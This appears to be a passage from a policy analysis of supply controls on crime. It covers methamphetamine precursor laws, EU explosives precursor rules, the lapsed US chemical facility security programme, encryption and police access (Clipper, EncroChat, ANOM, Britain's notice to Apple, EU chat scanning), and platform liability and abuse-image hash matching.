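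Enforcement rarely cuts supply this much or this abruptly. Dobkin and colleagues think this shortage and an Australian heroin drought were probably among the largest and most abrupt drops in drug supply in any developed country in 40 years. They warn against using the shortage to predict the effects of ordinary enforcement, because a small shortage may mostly deter casual users, who commit little crime and seldom end up in hospital.

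During this shortage, felony arrests for methamphetamine fell by half, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even though many police agencies believed that the drug drove both. Perhaps the users who committed most of the crime kept finding the drug, or perhaps they would have stolen anyway. In either case, the results would not have supported a government's claim that the action would reduce burglary.

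The effect was also largely temporary. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests came close to their old levels within eighteen months. For a year or more, fewer people still ended up in hospital, but the makers had evidently found new supplies.

Dobkin and colleagues report that each time Congress tightened controls on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, methamphetamine makers moved to whatever remained unregulated, and many ended up using cold medicine from ordinary shops. In 1988 Congress regulated the two chemicals in bulk powder but not in tablets. A 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets, and a 1996 law covered larger sales of medicines containing either chemical, except those in blister packs. Congress tightened the limits in 2000 but kept the exception for blister packs.

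### Cold medicine behind the counter

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and made shops keep them out of customers' reach. Most of these states also required identification, and 24 required a logbook, to stop buyers from evading the limit through repeat purchases. A federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006.

States adopted the limits at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare changes in states that had just adopted them with changes over the same months in states that had not. They estimate that the limits reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. The limits affected the smallest laboratories most, so domestic production fell by less, about 25%.

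People seem to have used as much methamphetamine as before. The share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive did not change significantly, nor did drug arrests, and the price, adjusted for purity, did not rise. Users were apparently buying methamphetamine from outside their state, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) saw imports from Mexico increase at about the same time. The evidence on consumption is indirect, since workers and hospital patients are not typical drug users, and the workplace data stop in April 2006, too early to follow the last states for a full year. However, the price, tests and arrests are all consistent with unchanged use.

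Some states went further and required a doctor's prescription. Mississippi did so in 2010, after Oregon. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2014), in *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs*, used a synthetic control, the method behind the Connecticut gun study, to compare Mississippi with a blend of mostly Kentucky, Tennessee and the District of Columbia. Over two years, police seized 1,209 small laboratories in Mississippi, 65% fewer than the 3,500 estimated from the blend. The researchers repeated the analysis for 48 other states and the District of Columbia and found no drop as large.

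The price of methamphetamine again did not change. Roughly 80% of the methamphetamine Americans used came from Mexico, so closing small local laboratories hardly affected the supply. Cunningham and colleagues had no direct data on drug use in Mississippi, and they caution that seizures also depend on how hard the police look. If officers searched less after the law passed, the 65% figure is too high.

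### What displacement left behind

These studies measure displacement, which is usually hard to see. The limits on medicine sales prevented about a third of the laboratories but little or none of the drug use. If nobody had replaced those laboratories' output, the drug's price would have risen or people would have used less. Neither change was detectable, so other suppliers must have made up most of the difference.

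Whether that is a success depends on which harm the government wanted to prevent. A home laboratory can burn its operator and leave toxic waste for the neighbours, and those local dangers end when production moves to Mexico. However, they accounted for less than 0.3% of the about $23 billion that methamphetamine cost the country in 2005. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for that year of $29 million for cleaning up laboratories and $32 million for injuries and deaths in them.

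Honest patients bear the burden of Mississippi's law. Suppose it made 200,000 of them a year spend an extra $50 each on seeing a doctor. Over two years that would come to $20 million, or about $8,700 for each of the 2,291 laboratories the law removed. The law would be worthwhile if the average small laboratory did more than $8,700 of damage to its surroundings, but that spending would be a poor way to reduce addiction.

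Buyers also adapted without leaving the state. To get around the federal limits, organised groups sent many people to buy a legal amount each, a practice known as smurfing. After Mexico restricted imports of the same ingredients in 2008 and 2009, some production moved back to the United States, where small laboratories became more common again.

Drug networks can also switch to new chemicals. The European Commission reports that they increasingly use "designer precursors", which existing rules don't cover. These have no known legitimate use outside research, so banning them would barely affect legitimate buyers. This kind of displacement is therefore easier to counter than a switch to another cold medicine, provided officials can keep up with the chemists. The EUDA (2026), the EU's drugs agency, assessed nine more precursors in 2025, and EU controls on them took effect on 18 September 2026.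 Parliamentary committees have since backed a wider law by 85 votes to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). The law would require online marketplaces to verify a seller's authorisation before a listing appears.

Someone planning a bombing is in a weaker position than a drug trafficker. The trafficker buys all year, earns enough to pay for a new source, and can import the finished drug. A lone attacker may have no criminal contacts and no experience of buying chemicals illegally, so a refusal at a shop could end his plan. But he needs to succeed only once, and he can choose a different weapon. In Nice in 2016 a man killed 86 people with a lorry. The methamphetamine results show that displacement can be nearly complete, but for these reasons they are a poor guide to how much to expect among bombers.

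### How the EU controls explosives precursors

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, divides explosives precursors into two lists. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use chemicals on the first list above a set concentration, though weaker household versions stay on sale. Anyone may buy chemicals on the second list at any strength, but sellers must report suspicious purchases.

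A country can make exceptions to the restriction by licensing members of the public to buy some of the chemicals, up to a higher concentration limit. Applicants have to show a legitimate need, and officials consider whether a weaker product would do and whether the applicant can store the chemical safely. Officials must also carry out a security screening that includes a criminal record check, according to EUbusiness. Most countries have decided that licensing is not worth the trouble. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists bans in at least 16 EU members and licences in at least eight. Some licensing schemes are very narrow, with Sweden's covering four substances and Portugal's covering one.

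Professionals don't need a licence, since companies use these chemicals every day, but the seller must check who the customer is, what business they are in and what they want the chemical for. The seller must keep this information for 18 months. When a private customer presents a licence, the seller checks it against their identity document. Each business in the supply chain must also tell the next one that a product is restricted, so that a shop doesn't sell it by mistake.

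For chemicals on both lists, sellers must report a suspicious transaction to the authorities within 24 hours, whether or not they completed the sale. They must also report significant losses and thefts. Warning signs include a customer who cannot plausibly explain what the product is for, wants an unusual amount or combination, refuses to show identification, or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Each country runs a contact point to receive the reports, and Germany has one in each of its 16 states.

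Suspicious-transaction reporting suits products that are too common to restrict. Suppose shops make a million sales of a chemical, five of them to people planning an attack, and staff report one honest customer in every thousand. The police would receive about 1,000 unnecessary reports and at most five useful ones. Refusing to sell to 1,000 honest customers in order to block at most five dangerous sales would be very hard to justify, but 1,000 discreet police enquiries may be tolerable. Most of those customers would never know they had been reported, although the police would have their names.

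The rules cover online sales as well as shops. An online marketplace must help ensure that its sellers carry out the checks. It must also have a way to detect suspicious transactions and report them within the same 24 hours. Without these duties, a buyer could avoid an attentive shopkeeper by ordering online.

### What the Commission found

The EU's first attempt to restrict explosives precursors, a regulation that applied from September 2014, let each country choose between a ban, licences and a simple register of buyers. Terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, in Brussels in 2016, and in Manchester and at Parsons Green in London in 2017. In its 2018 assessment, the European Commission concluded that the restrictions did not prevent people from obtaining and misusing precursors.

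The Commission blamed many sellers' ignorance of the rules and poor enforcement by some national authorities. It also blamed the mixture of national systems, which left security gaps and made it needlessly difficult for honest companies to trade across borders. These are largely failures of execution, so they don't show that controls on chemicals are futile. The 2019 regulation dropped the register and added stricter checks on buyers.

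The Commission withheld details of attacks and other incidents, saying that publishing them could expose weaknesses and endanger investigations. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the public cannot fully judge the evidence for these controls.

The European Commission has been evaluating the 2019 regulation and held a public consultation from March to June 2025. One question in its *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* was how serious a threat alternative precursors pose, which suggests that officials worry about displacement here too. The Commission promised a proposal to revise the regulation in 2026 in its *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025). Its counter-terrorism agenda, *ProtectEU* (2026), still described the review as under way in February 2026. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published the evaluation or the proposal, so there is no public assessment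 of whether the stricter rules work better.

### The American programme that lapsed

The United States took a different approach in 2007 with the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals from the facilities that held them or releasing them on site. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ran the programme in its later years. CISA classed as high-risk about 3,200 of the roughly 45,000 facilities that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023. Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors checked whether it followed the plan.

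They also had to arrange for staff, and visitors entering restricted areas unescorted, to be checked against the federal terrorist watchlist. Kelly Murray, who ran CISA's chemical security work and was urging Congress to renew the programme, reports in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023) that about 9,000 names were checked a month. She also reports about 160 inspections a month, more than a third of which found gaps in security.

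Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines the consequences. In a letter included in the report, the department says it vetted about 500,000 people over the programme's lifetime and found 13 on the watchlist (about one in 38,000).

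Companies now decide for themselves how much security they need. They can still check workers' criminal records but not the watchlist. CISA officials told GAO that the loss of vetting poses significant risks, and representatives of six chemical companies and three trade associations called it the most serious problem since the lapse. These companies want to keep a check that was once mandatory, although GAO cautions that so few interviews cannot represent the whole industry.

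CISA still offers voluntary help, but much less of it. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and the agency stopped most of its on-site assessments. GAO recommended that CISA develop a voluntary way for companies to have staff vetted. The department refused, citing legal and privacy concerns and the resources it would take.

### Why the quiet since 2023 proves little

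GAO describes no terrorist attack on a chemical facility since the programme ended. This does not prove that the programme was unnecessary, because such attacks are so rare that a few years without one should be expected.

Suppose that terrorists would succeed in such an attack once every 20 years on average with the programme and once every 10 years without it. The chance of no attack in the 40 months from the lapse to early December 2026 would then be 72%, compared with 85% if the lapse made no difference. A person who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability that the lapse made no difference at about 54%. Chance would become an implausible explanation only after about 30 years without an attack, which would have a 5% probability at a rate of one attack every 10 years.

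Supporters of the programme would face the same difficulty if they cited its record. If one attack were expected every 20 years and the programme had no effect, there would still be a 45% chance of 16 years without an attack.

A single attack would not prove that the lapse had done harm either. On the same assumptions, one or more attacks since the lapse should raise the probability that it had done harm from 50% to about 65%. Investigators would learn much more from how the attack happened. If the attacker was an employee on the watchlist, the lapse would look like a serious mistake. If he had no record, like the gunman in Las Vegas, the vetting would have let him through.

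Counts of all terrorist incidents are larger, but they vary too much to show whether the stricter precursor rules worked. The European Commission reports 57 incidents in the EU in 2019, 120 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Comparing 2019 with 2023 might suggest that the rules had failed badly, but the 2024 figure is almost the same as the 2019 one. Most of these attacks may also have had nothing to do with chemicals.

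Officials can learn more from events that happen often. They can send test buyers into shops, count thefts, and check how many suspicious-transaction reports lead to an arrest. Inspections gave CISA similar evidence, since an unmonitored alarm is a weakness whether or not anyone exploits it. But by June 2026 CISA had not assessed the effects of the lapse, and GAO judged the programme's old records too unreliable to use because CISA no longer maintains them properly.

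The 13 watchlist matches are the most concrete result, but they are difficult to interpret. CISA would have checked about 360,000 more names since the lapse, which at the programme's average rate would have produced about nine more matches. Being on the watchlist does not show that someone was planning an attack, and GAO does not report what became of the 13. The figure could also understate the benefit of screening, because people who expected to fail the check may never have applied.

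The vetting cost CISA about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting what the companies spent. If one match in 100 would otherwise have led to an attack, the government paid about $31 million for each attack it prevented. That would be cheap, since the Commission's 2018 assessment put the cost of terrorist attacks with explosives in the EU at €586 million in 2016. If only one match in 10,000 would have led to an attack, the government paid about $3.1 billion per attack prevented, and the money would probably have saved more lives elsewhere.

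## Encryption and police access to messages

A shop that sells explosives precursors can ask customers what they are for. No seller can question everyone who uses encryption, because encryption is mathematics, and anyone with a computer and a published description of a method can write a program that uses it.

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company that carries the message never holds the key, so it cannot read the message, and neither can a thief who breaks into its servers or a detective who brings it a warrant. WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage all work this way, and billions of people use them, nearly all for ordinary conversation.

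Criminals use encryption more to hide crimes than to commit them. The main exception is ransomware, with which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. A drug dealer's encrypted messages harm nobody by themselves, but they keep detectives from learning who ordered what. Encryption can therefore lower p, the chance of punishment, for any crime that people arrange by phone. It also prevents crime, because a thief cannot use a password or card number that he cannot read. Limits on encryption can thus make honest users easier to rob, which is a different kind of harm from the time and money that honest patients lose to limits on cold medicine.

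### Export licences and the Clipper chip

For most of the twentieth century, strong encryption was used mainly by armies and diplomats, and the US government classed it as a munition. Americans could use any encryption at home, but companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. From 1992, officials readily approved mass-market software for export only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

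A 40-bit key is one of about 1.1 trillion possibilities, which a computer can try in turn. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations and two larger machines to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machines would have needed 2^88 times as long to break the 128-bit keys in Netscape's American version, far longer than the age of the universe.

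In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to give Americans strong encryption while still letting police listen to calls with a court order. The National Security Agency had designed a telephone chip called Clipper. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a court order could obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the call's key and listen. Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, but the government hoped that its own large orders would make the chip a standard.

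### Why both controls failed

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the government's encryption chip. Before decrypting a call, the receiving chip checked that the block of data for the police was genuine, but the check relied on a 16-bit number, with only 65,536 possible values. Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then use the government's strong encryption without giving the government access. The delay made this impractical for phone calls, though not for email, and a longer number would have fixed the flaw. But the discovery embarrassed an agency that had asked the public to trust a secret design.

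Clipper's more basic weakness was that criminals and foreign customers could buy other encryption products. Foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose keys the U.S. government held. Few people outside the government bought the phones, and the project had ended by 1996.

The export rules failed for a similar reason. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and no one could recall them. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so a foreign criminal or government that could not buy American software had many alternatives.

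Programmers also challenged the export rules as limits on free speech, and the courts put pressure on the rules but never finally struck them down. The State Department had let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a printed book containing the source code of several encryption programs, but not a disk with the same code. Karn lost in a federal trial court in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own code, won in 1999, when a panel of appeal judges held that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the judgment never became binding. A different appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but left the government room to justify regulating it.

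The export limits mostly hurt lawful users and American companies. Software firms had to maintain two versions of a product or sell the weaker one to everybody, and they lost sales to foreign rivals. A committee of the US National Research Council, most of whose members had received classified briefings, concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. In January 2000 the government began letting companies export encryption of almost any strength to most private customers after a single technical review.

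In 2015, fifteen years after officials dropped the rules requiring short encryption keys, researchers found that about a quarter of secure web servers still accepted those keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using one. Officials had aimed the rules at foreign adversaries in the 1990s, but the weak keys left ordinary web users exposed.

### Evidence that encryption leaves behind

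Encryption usually hides what people say but not that they are talking. Phone companies and many app providers can tell police who contacted whom and when, and a phone's location records can place a suspect at the scene. Providers keep different amounts of this metadata, and Signal keeps almost none.

A message also has to appear unscrambled on a phone for the recipient to read it. Police can read it there if they seize and unlock the phone, or a witness can show it to them. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock the iPhone of a dead gunman from an attack in San Bernardino, California. It dropped the case when an outside firm unlocked the phone.

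Lawful hacking means breaking into a device or server with legal authority. It is slow and expensive, so police have to choose their targets, which protects everyone else. But it depends on flaws that the manufacturer has not fixed, and a government that keeps a flaw secret leaves every other owner of the device exposed. The WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread through a flaw that the National Security Agency had found and kept secret until its attack tools leaked.

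### EncroChat, Sky ECC and ANOM

Some criminals paid for more secrecy than ordinary apps offered. EncroChat sold phones for about €1,000 and charged €1,500 for six months' service. Users could erase everything on the phone by entering a special PIN, for instance if the police arrived. French gendarmes began investigating the company in 2017 because they kept finding its phones during operations against organised crime. They traced its servers to France and installed a device that gave them the users' messages. According to Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, the interception ended on 13 June 2020, when the company noticed it.

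By June 2023 police had arrested 6,558 people and courts had imposed 7,134 years in prison, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023). Authorities had also seized or frozen close to €900 million and seized 103.5 tonnes of cocaine. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, noted that officials did not say which authorities' figures they had added together. EncroChat had more than 60,000 users, so even if everyone arrested was a user, police had arrested no more than 11% of them three years after reading their messages.

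Belgian, French and Dutch police broke into a similar service, Sky ECC, and moved against its users in March 2021. After almost five years, Belgium alone had convicted more than 1,200 people and identified nearly 5,000 potential suspects, according to Belga's *Already more than 1,200 people convicted in Sky ECC cases*. The Brussels Times' *Belgium's biggest bust* reports that Belgian police seized nearly €183 million in the first three years. Prosecutors are still opening cases, and in 2026 they started a joint operation to bring Sky ECC evidence to courts in the Western Balkans (Eurojust, 2026).

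The FBI and its partners ran the encrypted phone service ANOM themselves. They distributed the phones through criminals who vouched for them, and the police received a copy of every message. When the operation ended in June 2021, officials reported about 12,000 devices, 27 million messages, more than 800 arrests and over 8 tons of cocaine seized. Worthy News' *Global Police Break International Crime Network* attributes these figures largely to Europol, the EU's police agency. ANOM may also deter criminals who never used it, because they can't be sure who runs the company that sells the next secret phone.

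Defendants objected that police had collected every EncroChat user's messages without suspecting each user individually, and that France kept its method secret. Most courts have admitted the evidence. English law generally bars juries from hearing intercepted communications, but the Court of Appeal ruled in 2021 that the EncroChat messages came from the phones' memory and so were not intercepted in transmission. In April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that prosecutors could obtain messages that another member state had already collected. It added that courts must disregard such messages if the defendant cannot effectively challenge them and they are likely to weigh heavily in the verdict. Australia's parliament passed a law in 2024 to confirm that police had obtained the ANOM messages lawfully.

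These operations were well targeted because few honest people pay €4,000 a year for a phone that can erase its own data. That reasoning would not justify copying every message on WhatsApp, where criminals are a tiny minority.

### How many investigations encryption blocks

Police argue that hacking cannot replace the access to messages they have lost to end-to-end encryption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025), they call this encryption "warrant-proof" because it keeps them from evidence that a judge has authorised them to collect.

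American wiretap records provide the best regular count of how often encryption prevents investigators from reading messages. In 2015, this happened in 11 of 4,148 authorised wiretaps, about a quarter of 1%, according to The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016). In 2025, it happened in 486 of 1,735, or 28%, based on figures in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Investigators were able to read the messages in about 7% of the wiretaps where they encountered encryption that year.

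The true share is probably higher, because prosecutors had not filed usable reports on 329 of the 1,735 wiretaps. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) explains that the count also leaves out foreign intelligence surveillance and recordings made with one party's consent. The count does not cover seized phones that police cannot unlock or wiretaps that nobody requested. Amy Hess, then a senior FBI official, said in 2015 that agents who expect a suspect to use encryption do not pursue a wiretap, according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015).

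An investigation can still succeed when police cannot read what a wiretap intercepts. The suspect may have talked carelessly on an ordinary call, or an accomplice may have kept the messages. Arrests from wiretaps rose by 3% in 2025, to 5,633, although the number of wiretaps fell by 24%. Convictions fell by 30%, but they often follow years after the wiretap, so one year's figure is weak evidence of encryption's effect.

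Figures on how often encryption blocks police can be unreliable. FBI leaders said repeatedly that agents had been unable to open nearly 7,800 locked devices in a single year. In 2018 the bureau admitted that it had counted many devices more than once, and *The Washington Post* reported that the real figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Encryption obstructs many investigations, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many offenders escape punishment because of it.

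### Whether an opening can serve only the police

Police argue for built-in access by extending an old principle: if a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's house, a judge should be able to authorise a search of his phone. Cryptographers mostly accept the principle but deny that anyone can build such access without weakening security for other users. Unlike a locksmith opening a single house, an access system built into an app is present on every user's phone.

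*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson and 14 other security experts, explains how building in police access would make messages less secure. Modern messaging apps discard each key soon after use, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. To answer warrants, a company would have to keep those keys, or a master key that unlocks them, and spies and criminals would have a strong reason to steal whatever it kept. The access system would also contain mistakes, as Clipper did.

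Supporters of access reasonably reply that companies such as Apple already guard a similar secret, the key with which they approve software updates. Anyone who stole Apple's key could put malicious software on many phones, yet Apple has kept it safe. Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed in 2018 that manufacturers protect an access key in the same way, and that it work only on a phone the police physically hold. But a company uses its update key a limited number of times, with a few trusted staff. It would have to use an access key for thousands of requests from many police forces, and some of those requests would be forged or come from governments that jail their critics.

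The breach of American telephone networks disclosed in 2024 tested part of this dispute. A 1994 law requires phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen to calls. Hackers working for the Chinese government broke into several of the largest companies in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The FBI and CISA reported that the hackers stole call records, listened to a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. CISA then advised people at high risk of being targeted to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

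Salt Typhoon shows that rich and experienced companies could not keep police surveillance data from a determined foreign state. It is weaker evidence that the access system caused the breach, because the public record does not establish that the hackers got in through it, and anyone inside the network could have intercepted ordinary phone calls anyway. A Greek case more clearly involved the misuse of an access system. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on the police wiretapping functions in Vodafone's equipment and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Neither case tests a design as narrow as Ozzie's.

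How much a government gains from access to messages depends on who keeps using the app once that access is publicly known. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, recalls that two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services. That is plausible for careless offenders but less so for the kind of people who bought EncroChat phones, and a competent programmer can still build an encrypted app from free code.

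Suppose an app has 100 million users, police access to its messages would solve 2,000 extra serious crimes a year, and a breach would cost the average user $200. One breach every 20 years would cost an average of $1 billion a year, or $500,000 for each extra crime solved. That might be worth paying to solve a murder but not a burglary. With one breach every 500 years, the cost would fall to $20,000 per crime. The disagreement between police and cryptographers is largely about how often breaches would happen, which no one can measure before the system exists.

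### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has tried to make Apple keep access to its customers' data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, puts the keys to most of a customer's iCloud backups on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot open those backups even when served with a warrant. In early 2025 the press reported that the government had served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order to keep the ability to open such accounts. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain that February.

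The government later narrowed its demand to users in the United Kingdom, and Apple challenged that version too, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). For almost two years, ministers would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple one. The judges found that confirming this would tell adversaries nothing they could not already learn elsewhere, Martin reports. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful and will hear that question in the first half of 2027.

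A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice only requires Apple to keep helping police as it has for years. That describes the aim fairly, since Apple could open most backups before it introduced the setting in 2022. But the clearest public result so far is that millions of law-abiding customers have lost a protection. Criminals in Britain can still store their backups elsewhere or not make any.

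### The EU's message-scanning proposal

Child abuse images are an exception to the rule that messages only conceal a crime, because sending them is itself an offence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for such material, including in encrypted chats. To do that without breaking the encryption, an app would have to inspect pictures on the user's phone before encrypting them, which is called client-side scanning.

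Companies may already scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo do so. An interim EU regulation adopted in July 2026 keeps this legal until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026). National governments and the Commission want to make the permission permanent. The European Parliament wants to replace it with compulsory searches aimed at suspects. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament insists on a judge's approval.

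By late November negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But in a draft leaked on 1 December, Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning, according to Reuter. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, a post by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, says that children are at risk unless the two sides agree without delay, according to O’Keeffe (2026), *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise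 EU law*. The two sides had not agreed as of early December 2026, and negotiators were due to finish on 8 December.

Parliament's version is better targeted, since it would spare people whom nobody suspects. But the company does not have the key to a suspect's encrypted messages, so even with a judge's order, it would need some way to change the app on his phone to search them. It could then do the same to any other customer.

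## Illegal content on online platforms

Unlike the carriers of end-to-end encrypted messages, the companies that run Facebook, YouTube and X can see nearly everything people post publicly on their sites. They can delete a post or close an account in seconds without knowing who the user is or what country they live in. This makes platforms an obvious place to control illegal content. Even so, legislators in the 1990s left responsibility for most illegal posts with the people who wrote them.

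### Section 230 and copyright notices

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Four years earlier another court had cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not review what it carried. Together the rulings gave companies a reason to stop moderating. Congress removed that reason in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what someone else posted and protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. Platforms can still face federal criminal charges and copyright claims.

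In 1998 Congress adopted a notice-and-removal system for copyright. A platform avoids paying damages for a pirated film if it promptly removes the film after the owner complains. The user who uploaded it can object, and the platform then restores it unless the owner goes to court. In 2000 the EU adopted a similar principle for all kinds of illegal content, protecting a host that did not know about the material or removed it quickly after finding out.

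These rules let a website publish material from millions of strangers without checking it first, as YouTube, Wikipedia and shops with online customer reviews do. Suppose a platform had to pay $100 for each illegal post it left up, and lost $1 of revenue for each lawful post it took down. It would save money by removing any post with more than about a 1% chance of being illegal, so most of the posts it removed could be lawful.

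Notice and removal creates a milder version of the same incentive, since a platform can lose a lot of money by ignoring a valid complaint but loses almost nothing by obeying a false one. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), studied a sample drawn from 108 million removal requests. About 4% of the requests targeted material that plainly wasn't the work in question, and more than a quarter raised some doubt about their validity.

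An early case showed the weakness of Section 230. In 1995 someone advertised T-shirts on AOL that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. At one point Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even though Zeran had told the company about the advertisements. The law made the anonymous poster responsible, but Zeran could not sue him because nobody ever identified him.

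### How software recognises known abuse images

Child sexual abuse material is the hardest test of leaving enforcement to the police, because the crime is grave and there is so much of the material. American companies must report it when they learn of it, but they do not have to look for it, though many do so voluntarily. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford University study, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) explain that requiring companies to search would probably backfire, because a company searching on the government's orders would count as the government's agent. Its searches would then need warrants, and courts could throw out evidence it found without one.

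Platforms detect illegal images mostly by matching files against a list of known ones. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, shrinks a picture to a standard size, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and records how brightness changes within each square. The resulting string of numbers, called a hash, serves as a fingerprint. A resized or slightly edited copy of a picture has nearly the same PhotoDNA hash as the original, whereas changing one pixel completely alters an ordinary cryptographic hash. The software declares a match if the distance between two hashes is small enough.

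The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs the American clearing house for reports, maintains one such list. Its analysts check a file at least three times before adding its hash. NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. One child's images have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. A match lets a company stop another copy without an employee having to look at it.

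Matching is about as well targeted as a control can be, since almost nobody has a lawful reason to upload these files. But it cannot recognise a picture that is not yet on a list, and a new picture is more likely to show a child who is still being abused. Companies use other software to look for new material, but it makes more mistakes. AI-generated images, which a later section covers, add to the number of files that are not on any list.

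### What 21 million reports measure

NCMEC received 1.1 million reports in 2014, 10.2 million in 2017, 21.8 million in 2020 and 36.2 million in 2023. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024 and rose to 21.3 million in 2025.

Part of the drop comes from a change in counting. The campaign group Fight the New Drug notes that NCMEC began letting companies bundle reports about the same viral item. Counted as separate incidents, the 2024 reports would have come to about 29.2 million, still well below the 2023 figure. Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023, which probably explains some of the remaining drop.

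Other changes pushed the total up. A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, requires companies to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, as well as child sexual abuse images. Platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The 2025 total also includes 1.1 million reports from Amazon about suspected material in AI training data, none of which contained information that police could use.

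The number of reports depends heavily on how hard companies look. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of the 2025 reports. When EU law stopped companies from scanning voluntarily in December 2020, reports about EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The crime is very unlikely to have fallen with them. NCMEC warns in its *Data Insights* that the figures do not measure how common the crime is.

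### Two thousand reports for one detective

About 77% of the 2025 reports concerned users outside the United States. More than 2 million concerned US users, and many of those go to 61 regional task forces that draw on nearly 5,500 police agencies and prosecutors' offices. In the 2024 fiscal year, the task forces helped with about 203,000 investigations and arrested more than 12,600 people, according to *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program*, a page from OJJDP, the Justice Department office that funds them. The federal grant was $39.9 million, or about $20 for each 2025 report about a US user, though states and cities pay most officers' wages.

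Indiana is one of the few states with figures for 2025. Its task force received 29,635 reports, carried out 3,164 investigations and made 499 arrests, according to 95.3 MNC's *ISP grows ICAC Task Force to over 500 officers to protect kids* (2026). That is one arrest for every 59 reports, and probably fewer if only arrests that began with a report are counted.

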